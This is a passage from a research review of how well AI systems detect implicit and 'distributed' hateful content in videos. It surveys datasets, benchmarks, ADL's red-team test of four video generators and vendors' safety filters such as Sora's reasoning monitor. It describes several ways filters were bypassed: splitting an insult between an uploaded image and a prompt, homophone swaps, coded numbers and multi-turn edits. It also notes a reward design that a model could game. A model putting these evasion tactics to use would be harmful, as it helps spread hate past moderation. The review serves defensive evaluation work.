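*HateMM* (2023) searched BitChute, a video site with little moderation, for terms from lists of hateful words. It labelled about 43 hours of video as hateful or not, and marked the frames that justified each label. Its best model combined pictures, sound and speech and had a macro-F1 of 0.790. This kind of search mainly finds people who use hateful words, so it would rarely turn up a wordless insult.

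Later datasets have finer labels. MultiHateClip, which draws on YouTube and the Chinese platform Bilibili, separates videos that attack a group from videos that are only distressing, according to Asia Research News' *Using MultiHateClip to enhance hateful video detection on YouTube and Bilibili*. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) divides about 1,000 clips in Mexican Spanish in a similar way. *DeHate* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these datasets, with 6,689 videos labeled as explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate. It also records which segments are hateful and whom they target.

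DeHate has proved much harder than HateMM. *CLARA* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) cuts each video at the ends of sentences, combines the speech, sound and pictures within each clip, then analyses the clips as a sequence. It scores a macro-F1 of 0.872 on HateMM but only 0.659 on DeHate. Its accuracy on DeHate is 73.5%, about five points better than calling every video harmless. Implicit hate may be one reason DeHate is harder, but these scores combine implicit and explicit hate.

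### ImpliHateVid

Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *ImpliHateVid*, do report separate scores. They collected 2,009 English videos from the video sites BitChute and Odysee: 509 with implicit hate, 500 with explicit hate and 1,000 with neither. They define implicit hate as prejudice expressed indirectly, for instance through coded language or context. Four students labelled the videos after practising on 50 that experts had already labelled.

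The labels are questionable. In the paper's example of implicit hate, a speaker says that another man will show "why liberals get away with political violence". This is a fairly open accusation, and the annotators' rules list characteristics such as race, religion and disability, but not political opinion. The harmless videos also average 175 spoken words, about twice the 80 to 85 in the hateful ones, so a model could use that difference to tell them apart without understanding any of the words.

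In the researchers' own system, a model first converts pictures, speech and sound into lists of numbers. Training has two stages. In the first, the system learns to give similar numbers to videos with the same label and different numbers to videos with different labels. In the second, it does the same for pairs of components, such as the pictures and the speech. The system also receives captions of the pictures and measures of the emotion in the words, and a final classifier combines everything.

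The full system had an F1 of 66.1 out of 100 on implicit hate and 57.0 on explicit hate. Implicit hate is probably not easier to detect, and the test results suggest another explanation for its higher score. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Rehman and colleagues report for the 401 test videos.

| Version of the system | Implicit hate labelled correctly (of 106) | Explicit hate labelled correctly (of 94) | Hateful videos passed as harmless (of 200) |
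|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcript only | 24 | 70 | 45 |
| Sound and pictures | 28 | 74 | 40 |
| Full system | 71 | 46 | 45 |

The full system let through exactly as many hateful videos as the version that used only the transcript. It was better at recognising implicit hateful videos as implicit, but it mislabelled more of the explicit ones. The distinction between implicit and explicit hate matters little for a filter that only has to separate hateful videos from harmless ones. In a separate yes-or-no task, however, the full system outperformed its reduced versions, with an F1 of 87.7.

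General-purpose models did badly. GPT-4o, which received only the transcripts, identified 4 of the 106 implicit videos and 9 of the 94 explicit ones. Rehman and colleagues attribute this to errors in the transcripts, but the wording of the question probably mattered too. When GPT-4 received the videos themselves, it flagged all of them in the yes-or-no task, but labeled about 90% of them "no hate" when the other options were implicit and explicit hate.

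### Distributed Implicit Harm

Implicit hate in these datasets can still sit in a single sentence or scene. Wang and colleagues study only videos in which it can't, the counterpart of memes whose picture and caption are each harmless. Let S(X) be 1 if X is harmful and 0 if it is not, and cut a video V into parts V₁ to Vₖ. The video is a case of Distributed Implicit Harm if it meets two conditions:

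- Every part is harmless alone: S(Vᵢ) = 0 for every i.
- Some combination of two or more parts is harmful: S(combination) = 1.

The researchers split videos either between scenes or between picture and soundtrack. In the first case, the harm is spread over time, as with the colleague and the skunk. In the second, it is spread over picture and sound, as when a voice says "love the way you smell today" over film of a skunk. In both cases, viewers have to work out a relation between the parts, such as an analogy, a contrast or a story that continues off screen.

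The definition depends heavily on where the video is cut. Each syllable of a spoken threat is harmless by itself, so the cuts have to leave parts that mean something. The second condition also doesn't require the whole video to be harmful. A film that shows two scenes that are insulting together and then condemns them would meet both conditions, although a filter should leave it alone.

Systems that look for the hateful moment in a video have particular trouble with harm spread over time. *Towards Training-Free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (Sun, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives every frame a score from 0 to 1. The system combines the speech at that moment with the picture, the on-screen text or the music, so it could catch an insult that depends on hearing certain words while seeing a certain picture. But if the insult depends on two scenes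 a few seconds apart, neither scene is hateful by itself, and there is no obvious frame to give a high score.

### Synthetic videos and a human check

Videos like these are hard to collect because keyword searches and frame-by-frame filters miss them. Wang and colleagues therefore used AI models to plan, check and generate short videos. Human reviewers removed the 4.75% that did not fit the definition or came with a wrong explanation, which left 9,725. Of these, 6,742 use only pictures and test harm spread over time. The other 2,983 have sound and test harm spread across picture and sound. Both groups include benign videos on the same sensitive subjects.

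About a fifth of the videos concern discrimination. The others cover politics, misinformation, violence, crime, sexual content, psychological manipulation and dangerous activities, so a score for the whole collection does not specifically measure how well a system detects implicit hate.

To check that the harm depends on the combination, the researchers showed 144 videos to 20 people. One group saw whole videos and the other saw the separate parts in shuffled order. Both answered the question "Does this video contain any harmful content?"

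| Harmful videos | Whole video judged harmful | Separate parts judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, harm spread over time | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| Synthetic, harm spread over picture and sound | 98.1% | 4.4% |
| From social media | 93.8% | 6.3% |

People judged only 3% to 6% of the benign videos harmful when they watched them in full, so they were not suspicious of everything. This is good evidence that the synthetic videos work as the researchers intended and that their meaning is not especially obscure. However, after a few videos participants could guess that the study was about hidden meanings, which gave them an advantage over a moderation model that normally processes each video separately.

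### How many the models caught

Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, first with a general moderation prompt and then with a policy that defined each harmful category. The table shows what share of harmful videos the best-known models caught and what share of benign ones they cleared.

| Model | Test | Caught, no policy | Cleared, no policy | Caught, with policy | Cleared, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
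| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over time | 17.9% | 97.1% | 44.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Over time | 20.7% | 99.8% | 38.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Over time | 11.2% | 100.0% | 14.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture and sound | 15.9% | 99.7% | 36.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Picture and sound | 22.0% | 98.6% | 38.9% | 97.6% |

Even with a policy, the strongest model caught only 44.3% of the harmful videos. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. With the policy, the small open model MiniCPM-V-4.5 caught 31.4% of the videos with harm spread over time, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4.

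These figures understate how many harmful videos the models flagged. A verdict counted as correct only if Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, also found the model's reasoning correct. A model that flagged a racist video for the wrong reason got no credit, even though its flag would still have warned a platform. The human participants only had to answer yes or no, so their 96% and Gemini's 44% are not strictly comparable. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models tested, and it has the best score in the table for picture and sound. That could be a coincidence, but it would have been better to use a judge that was not being tested.

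Stricter scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 would have had to give correct verdicts for faulty reasons on most of the videos. Counting its correct verdicts, regardless of the reasons given, would show whether it did.

The policy made a large difference to some models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more than twice as many of the videos with harm spread over time and cleared slightly more of the benign ones. If the policy had only made Gemini flag videos more readily, false alarms would have increased too.

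The gain also depended on the subject. Without the policy, Gemini detected 49% of the videos about risky activities but only 4% of the political ones and 10% of those about discrimination. With the policy, it detected 54% of the political videos and 31% of those about discrimination. Gemini may have interpreted many of the political videos correctly even without the policy, but classified them as harmful only when the policy included them. Similarly, GPT-5 did much better on H-VLI when it was given a list of kinds of hate. But the policy did not help GPT-5.4 with misinformation videos, of which it detected 3% without the policy and none with it.

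### Real videos from social media

Synthetic videos might be difficult because of flaws such as odd staging or badly rendered scenes, so Wang and colleagues collected 178 real harmful videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, along with 122 benign ones on related subjects. The harm is spread over time in 128 of the harmful videos and across picture and sound in the other 50.

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 51 of the 178 without the policy (29%) and 63 with it (35%). GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested only on the 128, caught 16 without the policy and 24 with it. Both models cleared at least 95% of the benign videos. So the models fail on real videos too, although Gemini without the policy did much better on the real cases of harm spread over time (33%) than on the synthetic ones (18%). The policy raised its score on the real cases only to 35%.

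The general result deserves more weight than the exact rates. The score for picture and sound has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 50 videos. The researchers also picked videos that fitted their definition, so the rates do not describe the harmful videos on a platform as a whole. A later section discusses how the rarity of these videos affects what such rates would mean for a platform.

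The three leading models above came out in early 2026, and their makers have since replaced them. The replacements may do better, but no results on this benchmark appear to exist for any model newer than those in the study.

### The opposite mistake

Although these models cleared nearly every benign video, tests on HateMM suggest that they are not generally reluctant to flag videos. In *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-Stage Adversarial Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and Fu (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a simple prompt and found that each caught about 98% of the hateful videos. But only 56% of the videos that GPT-5-mini flagged were hateful, and 52% of those that Gemini flagged. Given HateMM's mix of hateful and non-hateful videos, these figures imply that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 51% of the non-hateful videos and Gemini about 61%.

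These models are smaller and older than those Wang and colleagues tested, so the comparison is rough. Still, the pattern makes sense if models respond mainly to surface content. BitChute videos found by searching for hateful words are full of crude language and sensitive subjects, even when the videos are harmless. A video of distributed harm looks and sounds innocent throughout. A model that relies on crude material as a warning sign will flag too many of the BitChute videos and too few of the videos of distributed harm.

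Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms with a procedure similar to the simulated trial for memes in the previous section. A model describes each video neutrally, argues that it is hateful, argues that it is not, and then decides. The procedure lowered GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate on HateMM to about 39% with almost no loss in detection. But on Chinese videos from MultiHateClip, it cut the model's detection rate from 45% to 27%, apparently because the model too often accepted the argument that a video was not hateful.

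### Why more frames and sharper pictures did not help

Models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, so they might miss distributed harm because the sample leaves out an important scene. Wang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and an open Qwen model, varying the number of frames from 2 to 64 and the resolution from 240p to 1080p. Accuracy rose steeply up to 8 frames, but from 8 to 64 it never changed by more than 1.7 points. Raising the resolution above 480p made no measurable difference.

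This is because two frames can easily miss one of the scenes in a short video, while eight will usually include them all. Once a model has one clear picture of the colleague and one of the skunk, ten more of each add nothing, because the insult lies in the relation between the two. CLARA also gained nothing from more frames on HateMM, in tests that ranged from 40 to 120.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the parts but fail to reason about how they combine. The test rules out poor perception as the main problem, but it doesn't show what is. More frames would also fail to help a model that had not learned the relevant stereotype, or one that recognized the message but classified it as acceptable.

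The researchers also point out that models often judged the separate parts correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every part is harmless by design. A model that called everything harmless would judge all the parts correctly and miss every harmful video. The 34% of errors that Palaskar and colleagues traced to combining images and text are more informative, because many of the images and texts in their dataset were unsafe on their own.

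### Seeing, joining and knowing

In *HarmVideoBench*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by asking three multiple-choice questions about each of 1,379 harmful videos. One is about something visible or audible, such as a slogan on the screen. Another is about the video's message, which viewers can work out from the video alone by connecting several details. The third requires outside knowledge, such as what a gesture means in a particular community or what a stunt is likely to cause. Each question has one right answer, and guessing gets about 25%.

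| | Visible or audible | Message within the video | Beyond the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

The models did nearly as well as people at recognizing what the videos show. They were about 13 to 15 points behind in connecting details within a video, and more than 30 points behind when the answer depended on something outside it. This suggests that missing background knowledge is now a larger problem than connecting details, at least for these videos. The models did worse on Chinese videos than on English ones, and the gap was largest for questions that go beyond the video, as would be expected if local slang and history were the difficulty. But some of those questions are about consequences, so not every wrong answer comes from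 a gap in knowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right message for 85% of these videos, but without a policy it caught only 18% of the videos with harm spread over time. The tasks differ in that most HarmVideoBench videos contain some open sign of harm, the right interpretation is always among the answers, and the question indicates that there is a message to find. A moderation prompt gives no such hint, so the model has to detect on its own that two ordinary scenes might be worth comparing. It may therefore miss some of the harm spread over time because it never attempts to combine the scenes.

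HarmVideoBench can't be used to test whether a model wrongly flags harmless videos, because it contains none. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding difficult harmless cases, such as documentaries about hate speech.

### Step-by-step prompts

If models don't compare the scenes unprompted, telling them to should help. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to identify the parts of the video, analyse how they are related, and decide whether the result is harmful. They tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three mostly older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

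All four models improved with the prompt, and the weaker ones improved more. The researchers take this as confirmation that reasoning about combinations is the bottleneck. The result fits that view, but the prompt also directs the model where to look, much as the written policy specifies what to look for. Even with the prompt, the four models performed far worse than those the researchers had trained for the task. The researchers did not test the prompt on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4.

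### Training on distributed harm

The largest improvement came from training. Wang and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. In the first stage, each version learned to imitate written explanations that describe the parts of a synthetic video, why each part is harmless, and how their arrangement produces the harmful meaning. This stage alone brought every version close to the best untrained models.

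The second stage rewarded the model for its own answers, as CHIL, the method for memes in the previous section, also does. The reward for an answer was

R = 0.5 × reasoning + 0.3 × verdict + 0.15 × category + 0.05 × format.

Another model scored the reasoning, and the other reward terms were for the right verdict, the right category of harm and a complete answer. This stage improved the larger versions a lot but the smallest ones only a little. In total, training raised the detection rate of the strongest versions by more than 60 percentage points, and they still identified benign videos as harmless as reliably as before.

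A gain that large shows that even a 27-billion-parameter model can be trained to do the task, but it is less clear what the model learned. The training and test videos are different, but they came from the same process. If the harmful videos from that process tend to share a recognisable pattern, such as ending on a particular kind of scene, a model can learn the pattern instead of the meaning. Similarly, a model trained on MuPHI's memes did much worse on other collections.

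Some of the 60 points may also come from learning to write explanations that judge models approve. Half of the reward depends on another model's rating of the reasoning, and the benchmark counts a verdict only if a model approves the reasoning. If each term of the reward runs from 0 to 1, a wrong verdict with top-rated reasoning could receive 0.55, while a correct verdict and category with reasoning rated 0 would receive 0.5. CHIL avoids this by giving every wrong verdict a negative reward.

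The best evidence against these doubts is that detection also rose sharply on the real videos, which did not come from the synthetic process. The trained models also continued to clear benign videos in that set. But the set has only 300 videos, the same team chose them, and the same kind of judge graded the answers. A more convincing test would use another group's videos and score the verdicts alone. Swapping one scene for a harmless alternative would also show whether the trained models detect what changes the meaning.

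The study's first author did the work as an intern on the team behind Kling, the video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou, and a co-author works there. Kuaishou also runs a large video platform, so it has a practical interest in better filters. The models in the main results come from other companies and groups, so the study doesn't compare a Kuaishou product with its rivals. Even so, independent replication would be more useful here than usual, because the same team designed the definition, the videos, the scoring and the proposed fix.

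### A separate test on real short videos

*Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem using real videos. Its dataset, DeepHarm-7K, has 7,110 short videos from Chinese and international platforms, including Douyin, Bilibili, X and Instagram. One of the dataset's four harmful classes covers videos that make bad values seem normal, often without saying so directly. In one example, the pictures, sound and on-screen text together present a pregnancy as a reason for a man to avoid responsibility. These videos don't necessarily meet the strict definition of distributed harm, because one part may be objectionable by itself.

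An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model identified 27 of the 172 videos of this class in the test set, or 16%. Li and colleagues then gave it descriptions of the speakers' emotions and of background sounds, and split the decision into two rounds. In the first, the model chose a likely category of harm, and in the second it checked the video against detailed criteria and examples for that category. With these changes, it identified 73 of the 172 videos, or 42%, while the number it wrongly put in the class rose only from 16 to 19. F1 rose from 25 to 55.

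The researchers attribute the gain mainly to the two rounds, but their results make this doubtful for the implicit class. F1 was still 50 without the second round, and 49 without the descriptions of emotion and sound. Both reduced versions kept the worked examples in the prompt. The original model apparently did not have these examples, so they may explain much of the gain. The tests covered only open models. The full system may also have put some of the 99 videos it missed in another harmful class, where a platform would still have flagged them.

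The class is also harder to apply than hate speech. The annotators agreed well (kappa was 0.79), but all ten had trained together on the same rules, which draw on government guidelines and platform policies as well as research. People outside that group may disagree about which values are harmful, and a model could identify a video's message perfectly without resolving that disagreement.

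## What four commercial video generators refused to make

The tests so far used finished memes and videos, but a company that runs a video generator can step in earlier. It can refuse a user's request with a prompt filter, or make the video and withhold it with an output filter. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, sent 50 hateful requests to each of four commercial generators. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that the generators refused only 42 of the 200 requests.

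### Where companies check a request

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks at three stages:

1. Before generation, classifiers check the text of the prompt and any uploaded image. If they flag the request, Sora makes no video.
2. After generation, other models check frames from the video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. One of them is a "reasoning monitor", a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules.
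3. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to videos in the app's public feed. It also scans comments, takes reports from users and has people review some cases.

Suppose a user asks for the video from the previous section, in which a colleague walks into the office and then a skunk does. The prompt filter may have the best chance of catching the insult, because the prompt describes both scenes in one sentence. But the user could instead upload a drawing of the colleague and type only a request to cut to a skunk. OpenAI blocks a request "if text or image classifiers flag the prompt". That sounds like the filter from the first section that checks each part separately, which would flag neither the drawing nor the skunk. But OpenAI also calls its classifiers multimodal, so some of them may check the two together, as the experimental filters in the next section do.

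At launch, OpenAI limited this problem by barring video uploads and restricting photographs of people. By March 2026, users could upload photographs of friends and family if they declared that they had consent. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI promises especially strict checks on the results.

Once the video exists, the reasoning monitor could in principle connect the colleague in one frame with the skunk in another. OpenAI doesn't specify how many frames the monitor receives, or whether it receives them with the transcript. General-purpose models mostly failed at this kind of task in the tests by Wang and colleagues but improved a great deal with training, so a specially trained monitor might do better.

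A transcript also leaves out sounds that aren't words. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, a 2026 report by a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, found that people who make mocking videos of Jews often add the song "Hava Nagila" to signal who the target is. An instrumental version would not appear in a transcript.

*Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* (Swindle, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the trade publication AdWeek found many versions of a video of a man in a skullcap buried in money. A user had made the first one by remixing a harmless clip of a woman surrounded by soft drinks. The remix instruction named both the rabbi and the coins, so the prompt filter allowed the request even though the text contained both halves of the stereotype. Someone who saw one such video might wonder whether it was meant as an insult. Dozens of versions in the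 same feed leave much less doubt, but only a check that compares posts can use that evidence.

### What Google discloses about Veo

Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes how harmless text and harmless video can be degrading in combination, such as the text "image of a pig" with a video of a person from a marginalised group. Google therefore used a classifier that takes in both text and video to look for violations while developing Veo 3.

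The example covers only harm that comes from combining the request with the result. The user who asked for a pig would see the insult, but a stranger who later received only the video would not. Google doesn't discuss a case like the colleague and the skunk, where both appear in the video itself. It also doesn't say whether the filters in its finished products judge text and video together.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes the filters that apply when developers use Veo through the company's cloud service. They cover prompts, uploaded images and videos, and the output. A developer who asks for four videos and receives three can conclude that a filter blocked the fourth. Error codes identify the category, such as violence, celebrities or hate, but the only explanation of the hate category is "Hate-related content." Google reports that its safeguards reduced violations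 but gives no rates.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI does publish rates for its safety checks. It ran thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden videos through a version of Sora 2 built to comply with every request, graded the results, and then tested its checks on the finished videos. For extremism and hate, the checks blocked 96.82% of the unsafe videos and passed 99.11% of the harmless ones.

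These figures depend on accurate grading. If the grader overlooks a coded reference, the video counts as harmless, and a filter that misses the same reference is credited with correctly passing it. OpenAI gives no separate figure for coded or implied hate and doesn't explain who or what did the grading. It acknowledges that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

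### Fifty prompts on four generators

ADL's analysts tested Google's Veo 3, Hedra's Character-3, and OpenAI's Sora 1. Sora 2 came out during the testing, so they ran the same prompts on it within a week of its release. Some prompts openly used the phrases or symbols of extremist groups and mass shooters. Others used dog whistles, including allusions to Holocaust denial and antisemitic conspiracy theories.

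| Generator | Refused | Produced a video | Share produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 1 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Sora 2 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| All four | 42 | 158 | 79% |

The headline of the press release, ADL's *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025), says the tools complied with "at least 40%" of the prompts. That was the lowest rate of any tool, and the average was nearly twice as high. Some readers took it for the overall result. The Yeshiva World's *ADL Warns AI Video Tools Are Generating Antisemitic and Violent Content* reported that "nearly 40%" of the prompts had worked.

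Sora 1 refused nothing, so every prompt worked on at least one tool. Between 9 and 20 prompts worked on all four. The maximum is 20 because Sora 2 accepted 20 prompts. The minimum is 9 because at least two of the 42 refusals were for the same prompt, so the tools refused at most 41 different prompts.

### What got through

ADL describes eight of the prompts. Sora 2 refused four of them, each with an explicit warning sign: a figure drinking blood, the Twin Towers, the name of a school known for a massacre, and a rifle outside a mosque. Veo 3 refused only the prompt about the school, and Sora 1 and Hedra refused none of the eight.

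All four tools accepted the remaining four prompts, which look innocent to anyone who doesn't know what they refer to. One prompt produced cartoons of a child wearing a shirt with a three-digit number on it, the name of a network that exploits minors. Sora 2 also added speech the prompt hadn't requested, in which the child called the number lucky and fun to say. The generator had apparently treated it as an ordinary number. The likely cause is missing knowledge, and an up-to-date list of extremist names would help.

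Another prompt put the surnames of two school shooters on a shirt, with a heart between them. A blocklist would work less well for this prompt because one of the surnames is common, and blocking it would stop many innocent videos. The two names together are a much better sign that a prompt refers to the shooters. A third prompt named a website that hosts videos of killings, but replaced one word with another that sounds the same. The trick should fail once a character speaks the line and software transcribes it, unless the transcript also has the harmless spelling. Sora 2 checks transcripts, but it still released the video.

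The fourth alludes to the conspiracy theory that Jews control the weather. All the tools produced a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a machine. Neither the man nor the machine is objectionable, so this is harm by combination, and a filter has to both connect the two and recognize the conspiracy theory. Sora 2 did refuse another prompt that depends on a conspiracy theory, one that placed Jewish men in front of the Twin Towers. But the towers alone might make a filter more likely to refuse.

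The mosque prompt raises the same doubt. It included a greeting that a victim reportedly spoke to the gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Sora 2 may have refused the prompt because of the greeting, or only because it described an armed man outside a mosque. Running the prompt once without the greeting and once without the rifle would have shown which. On these eight examples, Sora 2 seems to have responded to open signs of violence or terrorism more than to hidden meanings, but ADL picked the examples, and the pattern could differ across the other 42 prompts.

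### How much the test can show

ADL doesn't report overt and coded prompts separately, so its totals don't show how well any of the tools recognises implied meaning. If half of the 50 prompts were coded, Sora 2's 30 refusals could include as few as 5 of those 25 or all of them, a detection rate anywhere from 20% to 100%. Veo 3's 10 refusals could include anywhere from none to 10 of the coded prompts.

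ADL also sent no harmless prompts, so a generator that refused every request would have come first. Sora 2 may have done well partly because it tended to refuse prompts about religious clothing or weapons in general. ADL could easily have checked for this by pairing each prompt with a near copy that lacked the hateful meaning, like the benign confounders in Hateful Memes. Examples include a weather machine operated by someone with no religious dress, or a Jewish man presenting a weather forecast. A filter that recognized the conspiracy theory would refuse the original and accept both copies.

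The count of 158 includes every video that a tool produced, whether or not it conveyed the message. ADL notes that the videos varied in how closely they followed the prompts. For example, Sora 1 makes silent videos, so its response to the mosque prompt counts as a failure even though it could not include the spoken greeting. Still, a company deserves little credit if its filter accepts such a prompt and its generator then renders it badly.

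An advocacy group wrote the prompts, and it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. A different mix of prompts could produce a higher or lower failure rate, so 79% doesn't estimate how often the tools would accept hateful requests from real users. The ranking is more reliable because all four tools received the same prompts and the differences between them are large.

Sora 2's place in the ranking may partly reflect OpenAI preparing for specific prompts. ADL had tested Sora earlier in 2025 and shared some prompts with OpenAI, and Sora 2 refused several of those. But even if as many as ten of the 50 prompts had been shared, and Sora 2 refused all ten, it would still have refused 20 of the other 40, compared with none for Sora 1.

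OpenAI reports that Sora 2 blocked 96.82% of hateful videos. At that rate, it should have let through one or two of ADL's 50, but it let through 20. The complete system should have done even better than 96.82%, because OpenAI's figure covers only the checks on finished videos and leaves out the prompt filter. The two organisations most likely counted different things. OpenAI measured how many videos it blocked among those it had graded as unsafe, and it may not have graded a child in a numbered shirt that way. If so, the 96.82% applies only to hate that OpenAI's rules and graders recognise, and it could stay that high even if most coded requests succeeded.

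It is also possible that OpenAI recognised some of these meanings and decided to allow them. CyberWell argues that AI companies' rules leave room for this because they ban "hate speech" in general terms and mostly don't name the groups they protect or mention coded hate speech. The models Wang and colleagues tested caught more harmful videos when given a detailed policy, so clearer rules might also help generators' filters.

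Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, does not want those rules to be broader. In the JNS article *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says*, he argues that "hate" and "extremism" are already too vague to moderate by. He would rather have companies deal with illegal content and policymakers deal with the algorithms that spread the worst material. His objection has some force for the weather machine, which could also appear in a satire of the people who believe in it. It has much less for the prompt about drinking blood, which three of the four tools accepted, because that prompt repeats a medieval myth used to justify violence against Jews.

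### The companies' replies

JNS asked all three companies for comment but quotes only Hedra's. Its chief executive, Michael Lingelbach, condemned antisemitism and said that Hedra bans people who try to get around its safeguards. He said the company uses several outside vendors for moderation and constantly re-evaluates them. Those vendors' filters produced only two refusals in 50, so they evidently missed much more than obscure codes.

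An OpenAI spokesperson told AdWeek, in response to the videos of Jews and coins, that Sora has several internal safeguards and that teams adjust them as they monitor trends, according to Swindle. In December 2025, OpenAI answered a complaint that people were using Sora to make videos that exploit human suffering. It said that people make and share AI videos with many tools, so dealing with deceptive ones "requires an ecosystem-wide effort" (Business & Human Rights Centre, *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*). The reply is reasonable in that a user whom Sora 2 refused could have gone to Hedra, but it doesn't explain why the tools differed so much on the same 50 prompts.

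ADL mainly recommended hiring experts who follow extremist language and testing generators against known stereotypes before release. Experts could supply the missing names and numbers. Testing against stereotypes would be more useful for cases like the weather machine, where no single word belongs on a list.

### Later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the test on newer video generators. ADL's next large study of AI covered more than 25,000 conversations, but JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists only language models as the systems tested.

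The closest thing to a later audit is CyberWell's collection of 307 antisemitic posts made with AI, which people shared between January 2025 and February 2026. Some carry Sora's watermark, and others came from Veo 3. One series made with Veo 3 shows Jewish characters who take groceries or a watch and claim that someone promised these to their people 3,000 years ago. The joke turns a religious belief into a story about greed without a single slur. Such posts prove that videos of this kind got past the generators' filters, but they can't give a refusal rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests the filters stopped. (Most of the posts that social media platforms failed to remove were also implicit, a problem for the later section on Meta.)

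### The products since then

Neither version of Sora is still available to the public as an app. OpenAI withdrew Sora 1 from American users on 13 March 2026 (TechInformed, 2026) and closed the Sora app and website on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end of developer access. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the decision to Sora's heavy use of computing power, not to its safety record.

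Google still offers Veo, now in version 3.1. For Veo 3.1 Lite, a cheaper variant, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the safety information for Veo 3 and reports no decline in safety in its tests. This is only modest assurance, because Veo 3 accepted 80% of ADL's prompts.

Google introduced a new video model in May 2026 in the Gemini app, where ADL had tested Veo 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions human and automated testing, "advanced production filters" and an invisible watermark. Google also held back a feature that changes what people in a video say while it studied how to offer it safely. The card gives no detection or false-alarm rates for hate. The watermark helps others identify a video as AI-generated, but it has no bearing on what the video implies.

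The new model also gives users more ways to divide up a message. It accepts text, images, audio and video, whereas Sora 2 launched without video uploads. A November 2026 update extended clips to 15 seconds and lets users edit a video over several turns of conversation (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). A user could ask for the colleague in one turn and add the skunk in the next. A prompt filter that checks only the latest instruction would miss the insult. A prompt filter that reads the whole conversation, or an output filter that examines the final video, would at least have both parts to examine.

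In Sora 2, OpenAI's most capable check, a reasoning monitor, examined only finished videos, and simpler classifiers handled the requests. OpenAI has since changed this, at least for still images. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, which covers the company's 2026 image generator, describes a monitor that also examines all the text and images a user supplies before generation starts. OpenAI trained this monitor to reason about the company's content rules and the intent behind a prompt. It could therefore compare an uploaded drawing of a colleague with a request to add a skunk, if it examines the two together.

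## Research filters that judge the prompt and the starting image together

Many video generators animate a picture that the user supplies, so a filter may have to compare the picture with the prompt. For example, a user might supply a drawing of a colleague and ask for the video to cut to a skunk. Academic researchers have published several such filters, along with their test data. But in most of the tests, either the picture or the prompt is harmful by itself, or the finished video openly shows the harm.

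### How ConceptGuard scores a request

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, describe a filter for generators that take a picture and a prompt. It relies on a list of 200 forbidden concepts, 50 each for sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. The filter compares every request with the list as follows:

1. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into a list of 768 numbers (a vector) and the prompt into another. It does the same with the name of each forbidden concept.
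2. A mechanism called cross-attention adjusts the picture's vector in light of the prompt, and the prompt's vector in light of the picture.
3. A small network decides how much weight to give the picture and the prompt, then merges the two vectors into one.
4. The filter scores how well the merged vector matches each concept. If the highest score passes a threshold, it treats the request as unsafe.

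For the training data, xAI's Grok-3 wrote 40 pairs for each concept, each with a harmful picture description and a harmful prompt, then rewrote both halves to make them harmless. An image generator produced the pictures. Training raises a harmful pair's score for its own concept relative to its scores for other concepts and its harmless rewrite's score.

The second step makes joint scoring possible because it lets the prompt change how the filter interprets the picture. But the training data does little to teach joint scoring, since every harmful request in it includes a prompt or an image that is harmful on its own.

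### Detection results

The table shows accuracy for each combination of picture and prompt, averaged over several wordings of the harmful prompts.

| Filter | Both harmful | Only the prompt harmful | Only the picture harmful | Overall |
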